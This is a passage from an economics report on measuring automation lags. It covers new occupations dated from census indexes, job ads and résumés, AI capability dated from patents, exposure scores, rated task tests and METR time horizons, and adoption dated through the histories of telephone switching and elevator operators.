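The matched figures also show no obvious trend. In 1950, 7.2% of US employment was in job titles up to two decades old, and in 2011–2023, 18.3% was in titles introduced over roughly five decades. Both work out to about 3.6% of employment per decade. Autor and his co-authors make this comparison but add that it does not establish a constant rate, because employment in new titles is unlikely to accumulate linearly.

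### Finding new work within months

The latest index titles in these studies are from 2018, so they can't be used to date work that began later. Two papers from 2026 try to detect new occupations from text that appears continuously, one using job advertisements and the other résumés.

Rawat (2026), in *Noise Is Signal*, collected 84,988 job advertisements from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2024. A program maps the advertisements so that similar descriptions lie close together, and marks any dense patch of at least 30 as an occupation. Each quarter, between 13% and 16% of advertisements belong to no patch. Analysts usually discard these, but Rawat reasoned that a new occupation would start out among them, because few employers advertise it at first. He found 412 small groups of similar advertisements among the leftovers, and 87 later grew into full patches.

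To predict which groups would grow, he scored each one on six features:

- how alike its advertisements are;
- how many ask for rare skills;
- how far the group lies from existing occupations;
- whether O\*NET already covers its skills;
- whether the number of advertisements keeps rising;
- whether different job sites describe the work in the same way.

High-scoring groups became recognised occupations after 1.4 quarters on average, and low-scoring ones after 4.1.

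Rawat's predictions two quarters ahead scored 0.74 on F1, which combines false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect forecast. The best competing method scored 0.58. Human raters agreed that 77% of the groups above his threshold were coherent emerging occupations. About 19% of high-scoring groups never became established, and some of these reflected terms particular to a single employer. For example, "AI solutions architect" looked like a new occupation in 2023 because one large cloud company was using the title.

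This validation has gaps because Rawat tested his forecasts on the second and third quarters of 2024, and the outcomes two quarters later fall after his stated corpus ends. The abstract also reports that four roles, including prompt engineer, had become stable by early 2025, which is after the corpus ends too.

He also checked the method on three established jobs, and it flagged data engineers in late 2022, three quarters before they formed a patch. But companies were hiring data engineers long before 2022. The method dated the moment when his sample held enough similar advertisements, and the sample nearly doubled in size over the period while the minimum of 30 stayed fixed. The score looks useful for spotting candidates, but its dates could be years late for any job that is rare in the sample.

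The résumé study, *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis*, sets a stricter test. Its author, David Nordfors, argues that an occupation exists when people share a vocabulary and also resemble one another in the rest of their professional background. Nordfors works for BOLD, the company that supplied the 8.2 million résumés.

To test the vocabulary, Nordfors shuffles each word at random among the résumés 200 times to estimate how often any two words would occur together by chance, then keeps only the pairs that occur together more often than that. A parallel test identifies résumés that resemble one another more than expected by chance. Nordfors then removes the shared vocabulary and checks whether the people still form a group.

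The tests gave a split result for artificial intelligence. A professional vocabulary formed quickly in early 2024, but the people using it never came together as a group. The earlier community of AI specialists dissolved as the tools spread, and workers in other occupations took up the new words. Nordfors concludes that AI is spreading through existing occupations and has not become an occupation of its own.

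The advertisement data seem to conflict with Nordfors's result, since Rawat's four highest-scoring groups in the third quarter of 2024 were all AI roles. Both results can be right, because Rawat looked for narrow roles that employers ask for, while Nordfors looked for a broad profession that workers belong to.

Nordfors's method also correctly recognised established occupations, which shows that it can identify an occupation once one exists but doesn't test whether it correctly dates when one emerged. A better test would use an occupation that formed during the period the data cover and whose beginnings are known from other records. The résumés start in August 2022, so few occupations qualify.

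### Errors in the start date

Late entry can be detected from earlier evidence of paid work, as with the Wright brothers' census answers. The delay probably varies a good deal. Clerks notice a fast-growing speciality quickly, but one that stays small may wait half a century to be listed. Comparing the lags for cybersecurity and wine service would therefore partly measure how fast each grew.

The Bureau's wait for enough answers also makes the average lag look longer than it was. If a few thousand people take up a new job and programs replace them six years later, the clerks may never see enough answers to add a title. The shortest lags then drop out of the data, which could hide a decline. Late entry of titles shortens the measured lags, but the two errors need not cancel.

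The 1990 and 2010 editions added very few titles, which Autor and his co-authors attribute to the Bureau's administrative priorities. They combine 1990 with 2000 and 2010 with 2018, which makes the dates less precise because the resulting vintages span 20 and 18 years.

The jump in the 1940s is harder to interpret. The share of workers in titles from the preceding decade rose from 2.2% in 1940 to 4.9% in 1950. Some of the rise came from new work. Counties where the government paid for war plants had 0.35 percentage points more of their workers in new titles in 1950 than similar counties without them, with no such difference in 1940. That gap is small compared with the national rise of 2.7 points, although comparing counties can't detect effects the war had everywhere. The rest of the rise could come from new work across the whole country or from a more thorough revision of the index.

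A rough check is to see which occupations gained new titles. If titles multiply in nearly every occupation at once, the revision is the more likely cause, because a new technology or a change in demand should affect some occupations far more than others. For this reason, the 2021 draft mostly compares occupations within a decade and avoids comparing the number of new titles across decades. This approach can't show whether Americans are creating new work faster than they used to, which depends on the totals.

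Some new job titles are new names for old work. "Chipper operator," for example, replaced "chipperman" without any change in the work. A renamed job can be recognized when its duties match those of an older title under the same code, often one that has just disappeared. A researcher who misses the connection dates the work's arrival decades too late. Lin discarded 310 titles from his 1991 list, which shows that the problem is common, and he had official conversion tables to help him. Analysts of job advertisements have no such tables, and employers have more reason than the Census Bureau to invent impressive names.

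**New tasks inside old titles.** Nordfors gives the example of a senior data engineer who now builds systems that let a language model look things up in a company's documents. The job title hasn't changed, so the index shows nothing new. Errors of this kind show up in job advertisements and résumés, when the duties listed under the same title change. They probably matter more than any of the others for recent work, if Nordfors is right that AI skills have mostly gone into existing careers. The 2026 study suggests searching the written census answers for new kinds of work instead of waiting for the index, and this might catch some of these changes earlier.

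The Bureau does not systematically remove extinct titles from its index, because someone may still report one. When researchers linked the 1940 index to the answers of the whole working population, about a fifth of its titles matched nobody, though some of these were probably linking failures. Autor and his co-authors conclude that the index cannot be used to date when any kind of work ended.

Vanished work also distorts the share of workers in new titles. A job that entered the index in 1975 and lost its last worker in 2005 adds nothing to the 18.3%, which covers only the new work that people still do. The figure therefore can't stand in for the creation rate in the lag formula. Even if titles corresponded perfectly to tasks, it would leave out new work that machines took over before the share was measured.

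### Putting a date on one kind of work

Because of these errors, the evidence usually doesn't support a single year. A better method is to write a description of the task and find every title that might cover it, including older and vaguer ones. For each title, the analyst notes the first edition of the index that contains it and the edition before. The Bureau recognised the work between those two editions. The analyst can then search older census answers, advertisements and books for people already doing the work for pay, and the earliest case found, if any, gives a second date.

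The index dates the arrival of aircraft design to between 1940 and 1949, while the Wrights' census forms date it to 1910. Suppose that by 1975 (an invented date) machines had taken over half of a calculation that aircraft designers had done since the job began. The lag is then 26 to 35 years by the index and 65 years by the census forms. Both figures belong in the estimate, because the difference between them is larger than most changes in the lag anyone would hope to detect.

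Comparing lags across periods requires the same kind of start date throughout. Only index dates are available for much mid-century work, while job advertisements can date recent work to within months or a few years. An analyst who uses the best available source for each period will date the arrival of older work too late but that of recent work almost correctly. This will make the older lags look too short and could hide a real decline in lags since then.

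## Dating when a machine could do the work

The technical lag ends when a machine can first do a task acceptably. For most of the last two centuries, patents are the only systematic record of when such machines appeared. Since about 2019, researchers have also been able to test AI systems on the tasks themselves and count how often they succeed. Exposure scores, a third kind of evidence, rate how far a technology could speed up a task. Economists use these scores far more than the tests, but a single set of scores doesn't show when a machine became able to do the task.

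### Matching patents to tasks

Comparing inventions with the work of their time requires a record of what workers did, but the Labor Department's first catalogue of job duties dates from 1939. Liu and colleagues therefore used a language model that searched the web to list the tasks of each census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010. It produced 84,393 entries, or about fourteen per occupation per decade. A second program turned each task, and a short summary of each patent, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

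The similarity score compares two lists of numbers, each representing a text. In an invented example with only two numbers per text, "connect callers at a switchboard" is (3, 4), a patent for an automatic telephone exchange is (4, 3), and a patent for a cash register is (5, 0). The score is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors, which are all 5 here. Compared with the switchboard task, the exchange scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the cash register scores (15 + 0) / 25 = 0.60. A score of 1 means the lists point in exactly the same direction.

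Liu and colleagues call a task exposed to a patent if the pair's score is in the top 5% for that period. For tasks from the 1940 census, they calculate the cut-off from patents issued between 1920 and 1959. They recalculate it for each census decade because the language of patents changes. They warn against reading long-run trends into the results, since about 5% of pairs exceed the cut-off in every period, however inventive the period was.

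That design suits their question of which occupations inventors were targeting, but it can't by itself date when a machine could do a task. If inventors receive 20,000 patents in a decade, the average task matches about 1,000 of them, so nearly every task will have its first match as soon as the records begin.

Dating needs a much stricter cut-off, and the date depends on which cut-off is used. Suppose the best match for the switchboard task scores 0.71 among patents up to 1891, 0.78 by 1905 and 0.83 by 1915. A cut-off of 0.70 dates the machine to 1891, 0.75 to 1905 and 0.80 to 1915. Liu and colleagues report that using the top 10% or the top 1% hardly changes their findings about employment, but the year of a first match is much more sensitive to the cut-off.

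The score works better as a search tool. An analyst reads the few dozen closest patents and looks for the earliest that describes a machine doing the task. In their published matches, Liu and colleagues link telephone operators to two patents for automatic exchanges, dated by their numbers to 1915 and 1922. But Almon Strowger had patented an automatic exchange in 1891, and one built on his design opened the next year. Using either listed patent to date the first capable machine, without looking for earlier ones, would give a date 24 or 31 years too late.

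Other matches are to the wrong kind of event. The method links a spindle for a cotton-picking machine to textile weavers, who use cotton but don't pick it. It links the refrigerator to dealers in ice, whose work became unnecessary without any machine learning to do it. A calculating machine matches an accountant's task of preparing financial statements, though the machine only did the sums. Liu and colleagues point out that a match can mean help as well as replacement. (How automating and augmenting patents have affected the demand for labour is a separate question, taken up later.)

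The task descriptions are another source of error. For 1940, 1980 and 2010, the researchers found that the model's lists matched the official ones much more closely than lists for randomly chosen occupations did. The 2010 match was so close that the model had probably found the official list online. No such check exists before 1939, and a model writing today about work in 1880 may well use terms that later machines made familiar, which would bias the scores towards finding a match.

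A patent shows only that somebody had described a machine. Some inventions never worked, and others went unpatented. The warp-tying machine is an easy case because, according to a contemporary account, one machine with a single tender replaced about fifteen hand operators. For most tasks, the analyst has to look for such evidence separately, and the date is best given as a range from the patent to the first known machine in service.

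Patents are least useful for dating when recent AI could do a task, because a general-purpose language model can draft a contract or summarise a complaint without anyone having patented a machine for either.

### Exposure scores

The most widely used exposure scores come from a rubric that Tyna Eloundou and co-authors published in 2023. GPT-4 read each task in O\*NET and judged whether access to a language model could halve the time it takes without loss of quality. It put a task in class E1 if a language model could do this by itself, E2 if the model would also need additional software, E3 if the model would need the ability to interpret images, and E0 otherwise. E1 tasks score 1, E0 tasks score 0, and E2 and E3 tasks usually score one half.

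Counting E2 tasks, which need extra software, at half weight is a convention. Suppose an occupation's workers spend 35% of their time on E1 tasks, 40% on E2 tasks and 25% on E0 tasks. Its exposure is 0.55 with the usual weight, 0.35 if E2 tasks count for nothing and 0.75 if they count in full. Analysts often call an occupation exposed when its score is above 0.5, so this one would count as exposed under the usual or full weight, but not if E2 tasks count for nothing.

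Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, measured how much such choices matter nationally. They had seven openly available models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs. Each model received recent news and research passages about the task and facts about the workplace, then had to split the task into steps and find the one that takes the most time. The researchers weighted the models so that the combined score best matched what people use the AI system Claude for. The table gives the number of American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 under the 2023 scores and under the new index.

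| Weight on tasks needing extra software or vision | 2023 scores | 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the weight, because it expresses how much credit to give software that nobody has built. That seems right for their purpose. For dating, the weight should be zero, because the technical lag ends when a capable machine exists, and a task that needs unbuilt software doesn't have one yet. Even an E1 rating is generous as evidence that the lag has ended, because a person who works twice as fast with a machine's help is still doing the task.

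The larger difficulty is that a score shows only when someone rated the task. If GPT-4 rated a task E1 in 2023 and was right, a machine could help with it by 2023, but the rating would be the same if machines had been able to help since 2020. Economists were still using the 2023 scores in 2026, and those scores miss everything AI systems became able to do in between.

Repeating the exercise gives an interval for when a task became feasible. If a task rates E0 in one edition and E1 in the next, it became feasible between the two, provided that nothing else changed. Usually, though, something else has changed. Court reporters scored 0.96 in 2023 and 0.21 in the 2026 index, although machines certainly didn't get worse at transcribing speech in those three years. The rubric, the models doing the rating and the instructions had all changed.

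Changing only the instructions can greatly change the results. With the same models and the same calibration to Claude usage, 49.9 million workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 when the instructions leave out the news passages, workplace facts and step-by-step procedure. Including them moves 136 occupations, with 19.8 million workers, below 0.5. If a new edition of an index made this change, AI would appear to have become much less capable.

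Mouchel and colleagues designed their index to be rerun on a schedule, with every dated edition kept so that users can compare each task's scores over time. Dating requires such comparisons, but the editions so far cover far too short a time to date much. The ratings also miss real capability. The calibrated index rates as E0 23.6% of the 1,288 tasks for which they had evidence of Claude use. Most of these tasks involve some drafting within a job whose slowest step is something else.

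Monthly data can't show when a machine became able to do a task unless someone also updates the task's rating. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) extracted 44,479 kinds of task from 752.6 million Chinese job advertisements posted between 2022 and 2026. They scored each for how far a language model could take it over, and the scores correlate at 0.73 to 0.79 with the leading published measures. Their index can change every month, but because each task has one fixed score, it changes only when employers advertise different work. To date when a model became able to do a task, they would have to rescore the task as the technology improves, which their design allows.

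### Testing machines on the tasks themselves

The most direct evidence comes from giving the task to a machine and asking someone who knows the work whether the result is good enough. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, did this for 6,648 tasks from O\*NET. They started from tasks that, by GPT-4's estimate, a language model could speed up by at least 10%, and wrote one or two concrete assignments for each. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each assignment. People with experience of the job then made more than 60,000 evaluations, rating the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them.

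A rating of 7 or more means that the answer is usable without edits, which is close to what "acceptably" means in the definition of the technical lag. Across all the models, 60% of answers reached 7, 49.7% reached 8 (the quality of an average worker), and 27% reached 9 (better than an average worker). The best models available in the second quarter of 2024 scored 7 or more on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and those available in the third quarter of 2025 did so on just above 70%.

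Turning these rates into a date requires deciding what success rate counts as being able to do the work. A 60% rate is 1.5 successes per failure and a 70% rate is 2.3, so the odds of success grew by a factor of about 1.56 in fifteen months. If the odds keep growing at a constant rate, as the study's statistical model assumes, the two figures imply the following dates for a task of an hour and a half.

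| Success rate that counts as capable | Date the best models reach it |
|---|---|
| 50% | early 2023 |
| 60% | spring 2024 |
| 70% | summer 2025 |
| 80% | early 2027 |
| 90% | mid-2029 |

Only the 60% and 70% rows are observed, and the rest are illustrative calculations. Raising the threshold from 60% to 90% delays the date by five years, longer than the whole period the study covers. Requiring the quality of an average worker, at the same pace of improvement, would add a little over a year to the date in each row.

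The right threshold depends on the use. Esposito and Zhang's firm, which pays people to check and correct the machine, could do well with a 60% success rate if checking is quick. Where errors are costly and hard to notice, 90% may be too low. Requiring perfection makes no sense, because people fail at these tasks too. The natural benchmark is the success rate of the workers who would otherwise do the job, but the study didn't have workers do the assignments.

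Dating a single task also requires repeated attempts at that task, because an average over many tasks can hide differences between them. A 60% rate could mean that models do six tasks in ten reliably and never manage the other four. The average is better suited to describing a whole class of tasks, and classes differ. Answers reached a 7 on 49.8% of legal tasks and 69.0% of installation and repair tasks that involve text. At the pace above, the legal tasks would reach any given threshold more than two years after the repair tasks.

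Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 on most of their tasks. They regard this as a fast scenario, since growth in computing power may slow. Their dates may also be too early because every assignment came with all the information needed to do it, and the models couldn't open files or talk to anyone. In an office, finding that information can be the hard part, as in Epoch AI's email example.

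This design has one large advantage for measuring lags. Because models released at different times attempted the same kinds of task, the researchers could compare the capabilities of 2024 and 2025 using one set of raters and one scale. Others could apply the same approach to new work by giving it to old models as well as current ones. If a model that predates a task can do it, the technical lag is negative. O\*NET tasks are a poor source of such cases because the database is slow to add new occupations.

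### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and each AI by the length of task it can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure as the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

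*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates an AI's time horizon. Contractors with about five years' experience attempt each task, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts. An AI then attempts the task six times, and a program scores each attempt. METR fits a falling curve to the AI's success rate against human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter horizon. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

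*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post quoting METR's results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, up from a previous best of 1 hour 50 minutes. So at the 50% threshold, machines became able to do two-hour software tasks in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches two hours about nine months later, in May 2026.

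Moving the threshold from 50% to 80% therefore delays the date by nine months for METR's software tasks, and by almost four years in the table built from the workers' ratings. Mertens and colleagues looked for reasons why the two sets of results differ. In METR's data, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, but in theirs it falls by only 6.6 percentage points for a task ten times as long. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed this contrast, and errors in Mertens and colleagues' task lengths would have to be implausibly large to explain it.

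They favour the explanation that METR's tasks have definite right answers while most office work does not. If so, a capability date means something different for each kind of work. For checkable tasks of a given length, models go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within about a year, so a single date describes the change fairly well. The success rate on open-ended work rises gradually, so the date depends largely on which threshold the analyst picked.

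METR's time horizon estimates have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR staff member, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to The Information's account of the update, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models reach about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

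Individual time horizons are uncertain, but they double so quickly that the dates are less so. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test it. That is a factor of twelve, which is under four doublings, or about fifteen months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or five months. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or little more than a month.

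For short tasks, the time a person needs is a poor guide to when AIs could first do them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AIs. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes thirteen months to go from 3 minutes to 30, so an analyst would date tasks of those two lengths about a year apart even though AIs could do both at nearly the same time. They also note that METR had no usable human timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

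How well clean, self-contained tasks represent work matters much more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Both gaps are more than five doublings, so a date from METR's trend would be at least twenty months early for the companies' real work. It would be even earlier if Naam is right that the gap is widening.

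The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AIs designed for them were useful, and that AIs were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. By that standard, the technical lag for those tasks had not ended by November 2026. An estimate of the lag should record these tasks as not yet automated instead of leaving them out.

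The table compares the methods. The errors for the two kinds of test come from the calculations above.

| Method | Event it dates | Years covered | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent matching (Liu and colleagues), then reading the patents | Someone describes a machine for the task | Tasks 1850–2010, patents 1836–2024 | Decades late if the match is to an improved version of an older machine; early if the invention didn't work |
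| One set of exposure scores | None; the task was feasible by the scoring date, if the rating is right | 2023 or 2026 | Unbounded, since the true date could be any earlier year |
| Repeated exposure scores (Mouchel and colleagues) | First edition that rates the task directly exposed | From 2026 | The gap between editions, and more if the models or instructions change |
| Workers rating AI answers (Mertens and colleagues) | First model whose answers are usable without edits at a chosen rate | 2024–2025 | Nearly three years between thresholds of 60% and 80% |
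| Time horizons (METR) | First model to complete software tasks of a given length at a chosen rate | Models since 2019 | About five months either way for checkable tasks; twenty months or more too early for messy work |

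## Dating when machines took the work over

To find the year the adoption delay ended, an analyst needs a record of how much of the work machines did each year, measured in units of the task, such as calls connected or invoices checked. Such records are rare, so researchers usually use the number of machines installed, the number of workplaces that have one, or the number of people still in the job. These measures can give dates decades apart. Nearly all of these figures survive for the American telephone system, so an analyst can work through that case in full.

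### Connecting telephone calls, 1878 to 1983

The Bell company opened its first telephone exchange in New Haven, Connecticut, in 1878. Operators there connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, so the task dates from that year. MIT Technology Review's *No Operator, Please* (2000) dates the first automatic exchange, built on Strowger's design, to 3 November 1892 in La Porte, Indiana, where callers worked the switch from their own telephones.

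AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies, followed 27 years later. Its *100 years ago* puts the first Bell dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, on 8 November 1919. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) reconstructs the delay from the company's archives. AT&T's pilot tests of automatic equipment in the early 1900s brought no real savings or improvement in service. Its engineers did not advise the local Bell companies to install automatic switching until 1917, and then only in large cities.

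Exchanges then converted one by one. By the end of 1925, about 1.5 million of Bell's 12.7 million telephones (12%) were automatic, according to Time's *Business*. The share reached 32% in 1930 and 60% in 1940. The last Bell exchange to convert was on Santa Catalina Island, California, in 1978. The Maine State Museum records that the last commercial switchboard in the country, at a small independent company with 481 customers, closed in 1983.

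A straight line between the 1930 and 1940 figures crosses 50% in 1936. The Depression slowed new installations in the late 1930s, so the true curve probably rose faster at first and reached 50% a little earlier. The table uses 1936 and shows how the two parts of the lag depend on the other dates.

| First capable machine | Takeover | Technical lag | Adoption delay | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1892, first automatic exchange | 1936, half of Bell telephones | 14 | 44 | 58 |
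| 1917, AT&T judges it ready for big cities | 1936, half of Bell telephones | 39 | 19 | 58 |
| 1892, first automatic exchange | 1978, last Bell exchange | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The first two rows imply different causes for the lag. If the machine was ready in 1892, slow adoption accounts for three-quarters of the lag, but if it was ready in 1917, slow invention accounts for two-thirds. Each date is right for a different task. Strowger's equipment suited small rural exchanges, where independent companies could not afford operators around the clock, and some of them adopted it early. In large cities, machines did not match operators on speed and errors until about 1917. An analyst who describes the task as "connecting local calls", without giving the size of the exchange, can defend either date.

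The takeover date also has a weakness, because it is based on the share of telephones on dial, while the definition is based on the share of calls. According to Time's article, a call went through automatically only if the person being called also had an automatic telephone. Otherwise the caller dialled an operator, who plugged in the connection by hand. If people had called one another at random, 60% of telephones on dial would have meant only 36% of calls (0.6 × 0.6), and machines would not have connected half of all calls until about 71% of telephones were on dial. Bell reached that level some time after 1940, probably after the war, since wartime limits on copper stopped new installations. But people mostly call their neighbours, and smaller cities converted all at once, so the true share of local calls was closer to 60% than to 36%. The adoption delay from 1892 is therefore at least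 about 44 years and could be a decade longer.

The takeover looks much less advanced when measured by cities instead of telephones. By the 1940 census, more than half of telephones were dial, but only 332 of the nearly 3,000 cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, or 11%, had any dial service. Those cities held more than half of the urban population.

### What happened to the operators

The number of telephone operators is a poor measure of when machines took over their work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* counts about 249,000 operators in 1930, 214,000 in 1940, 375,000 in 1950 and 420,000 in 1970. Bell had automated nearly all of its exchanges by 1970, but operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and many worked private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and offices. If we dated automation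 by the year when the workforce had halved, we would conclude that it had not happened by 1970.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, separate the machine's effect from the growth in calls by comparing cities before and after conversion with similar-sized cities that still had operators. They could do this because AT&T converted cities in different years. They found the dates by reading more than 26,000 newspaper pages, since local papers had to tell subscribers when to start dialling. Most of the analysis covers 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which converted by 1940. In cities of that size everyone usually switched on the same day, so the periods before and after conversion are clearly separated.

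After a city converted to mechanical switching, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators there fell by 50% to 80%. Employment, marriage and school enrolment had followed similar paths in the converting and comparison cities in the decades before, which makes it less likely that something else caused the drop. In 1917, AT&T's engineers had predicted that they would need up to 80% fewer operators in large cities.

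The fall was smaller for operators of all ages. The 2021 study reports it as "nearly 50%", but its estimate is a fall of 0.44 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%. Older operators kept more of the remaining work because it called for experience. Conversion removed the task of connecting local calls, leaving a smaller job made of harder tasks and a workforce about a year and a half older on average.

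The drop in one city also gives a much more precise date than any national series can. Once the wires were ready, the changeover took a few minutes, and machines went from handling none of a town's local calls to nearly all of them. The long national curve mostly reflects how many towns had converted by each date.

Ten years after losing their jobs, operators were less likely to be working, and those who were working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Women who came of working age after the conversion were as likely to have a job as those who came of age before it, mostly as secretaries or in food service. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as new work employing people whom automation had displaced.

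### Why AT&T waited

AT&T seemed likely to automate early. It built its own equipment, had plenty of capital, and knew Strowger's switch well. It was also short of operators. In an internal memorandum of 1930, the company warned that at its current rate of growth it would soon need most of the suitable young women in American cities.

Feigenbaum and Gross give two reasons for the delay, each for a different period. Up to about 1919, the main obstacle was that nearly everything else in the business depended on operators. They timed calls, wrote the tickets that became bills, and helped callers who didn't know a number. Subscribers asked for a number by exchange name and four digits, which they couldn't dial until AT&T put letters beside the numbers on the dial. Dial service also required new telephones in every home, new directories, different accounting, regulators' approval of new rates,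 and customers willing to do work the company had done for them. Preparing a single exchange took two to three years.

In their model, a firm carries out several activities, and one task, here connecting calls, is part of all of them. Automating the shared task saves money in every activity, but the firm also gains when the shared task and the rest of the activity are done in the same way, by people or by machines. To illustrate with invented figures that obey the model's equations, suppose an activity costs 0.80 when people do everything. Automating the shared task saves 0.15, but the mismatch with the rest of the activity costs 0.20, so the total would rise to 0.85 and the firm does nothing. Automating the whole activity would lower the cost to 0.50, but the firm would have to buy machines for everything at once. Such a firm can therefore go years without responding to better switches and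 then make many changes together.

After 1919 this obstacle was largely gone, and town size explains the rest. Among the fifty largest cities in 1910, 98% had at least some dial service by 1940. The rate was 79% for the next fifty, 31% for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for smaller ones. An exchange with 45,000 subscribers has over a billion possible connections, so operators in large manual exchanges had to pass calls to one another and learn ever more of the board. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service grows with the number of possible connections, so that a town ten times as large saves about a hundred times as much by automating. Catalina Island, with some 2,000 people, stood to save very little.

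The model's squared relationship is probably too steep. The paper's industry table shows employees per million calls falling from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had any dial telephones. That average covers all telephone workers and many small towns, so it doesn't rule out rising costs in New York or Chicago, but it is hard to reconcile with costs rising as steeply as in the model. The ranking of cities by size holds even if the exact formula is wrong.

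Monopoly might explain the delay instead, since AT&T had little competition and regulators limited its return on capital. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that this kind of regulation rewards capital spending, because a company can use it to justify higher rates, and that state-run telephone services in Britain and Australia were about as slow to automate. The comparison weakens the monopoly explanation but doesn't rule it out, because those services were monopolies too.

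Other technologies had much shorter delays. Farmers took up hybrid seed corn quickly wherever it suited local conditions, because it required little change in how they farmed, and doctors adopted antibiotics without reorganising medicine. But shops got little from barcode scanners until they had stock-keeping software, new packaging from suppliers and retrained staff. When the American tax authority computerised its returns in the 1960s, it had to introduce a new system of taxpayer numbers and move work between offices. The number of other tasks connected to a task therefore seems to predict its adoption delay better than how impressive the machine is. This evidence comes from individual cases, though, and nobody has measured the relationship across many tasks.

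### Elevator operators

Running an elevator is simpler than switching calls, and few other activities in a building depend on it. It is also the standard example of a job that machines ended. Charter reports that the economist James Bessen reviewed the 271 occupations in the 1950 census and found that elevator operator was the only one that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Telephone operators survived as an occupation, so a count of vanished occupations misses the automation of call switching.

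The elevator is a well-known example, but the dates of its automation are uncertain. Fox News, citing NPR, dates the automatic elevator to 1900 and says that Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable in one. The Health Care Blog quotes an elevator engineer who dates push buttons to 1892, automatic doors to 1948, and the first elevator without an operator to 1950, in an office building in Dallas. The dates seem to refer to different tasks. Machines could move the car between floors long before they could also open the doors and look after the passengers.

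The Census Bureau counted about 13,000 elevator operators in 1900, 97,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. If the decline from 1960 to 1970 was steady, the number fell below half its peak in 1967. Automatic elevators probably made half of all trips some years before that, because new buildings were adding elevators. The adoption delay is therefore at most 67 years measured from 1900, or 17 years measured from 1950.

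If 1950 is right, machines took over this isolated task about as fast as they took over big-city switching after 1917, and with far less reorganisation. If 1900 is right, passengers took half a century to trust a machine that required almost no other changes, and a theory based on connections between tasks cannot explain the delay. Settling the question would require records of elevators sold with and without operator controls, which would also supply the missing measure of volume.

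### First use and heavy use across countries

For most inventions nobody kept a series like Bell's, so economists who study diffusion have had to infer when a technology arrived in a country from how much the country used it later. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn did this for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), using quantities such as the tonnage of steamships or the number of telephones. In their model, use of a new technology grows very fast just after it arrives and then slows towards the growth rate of the economy as a whole. They can therefore date the arrival from the bend in the curve. If a country's use is still climbing steeply, the technology came recently, and if the curve has flattened, it came long ago.

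In "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with wide variation, and that the delay was shorter for later inventions. They measured the time from invention to first use, which doesn't include how long the technology then took to do half of any task. Many of the technologies also didn't replace a particular group of workers. The results therefore don't show that machines now take over work faster, though they are often quoted as evidence of it.

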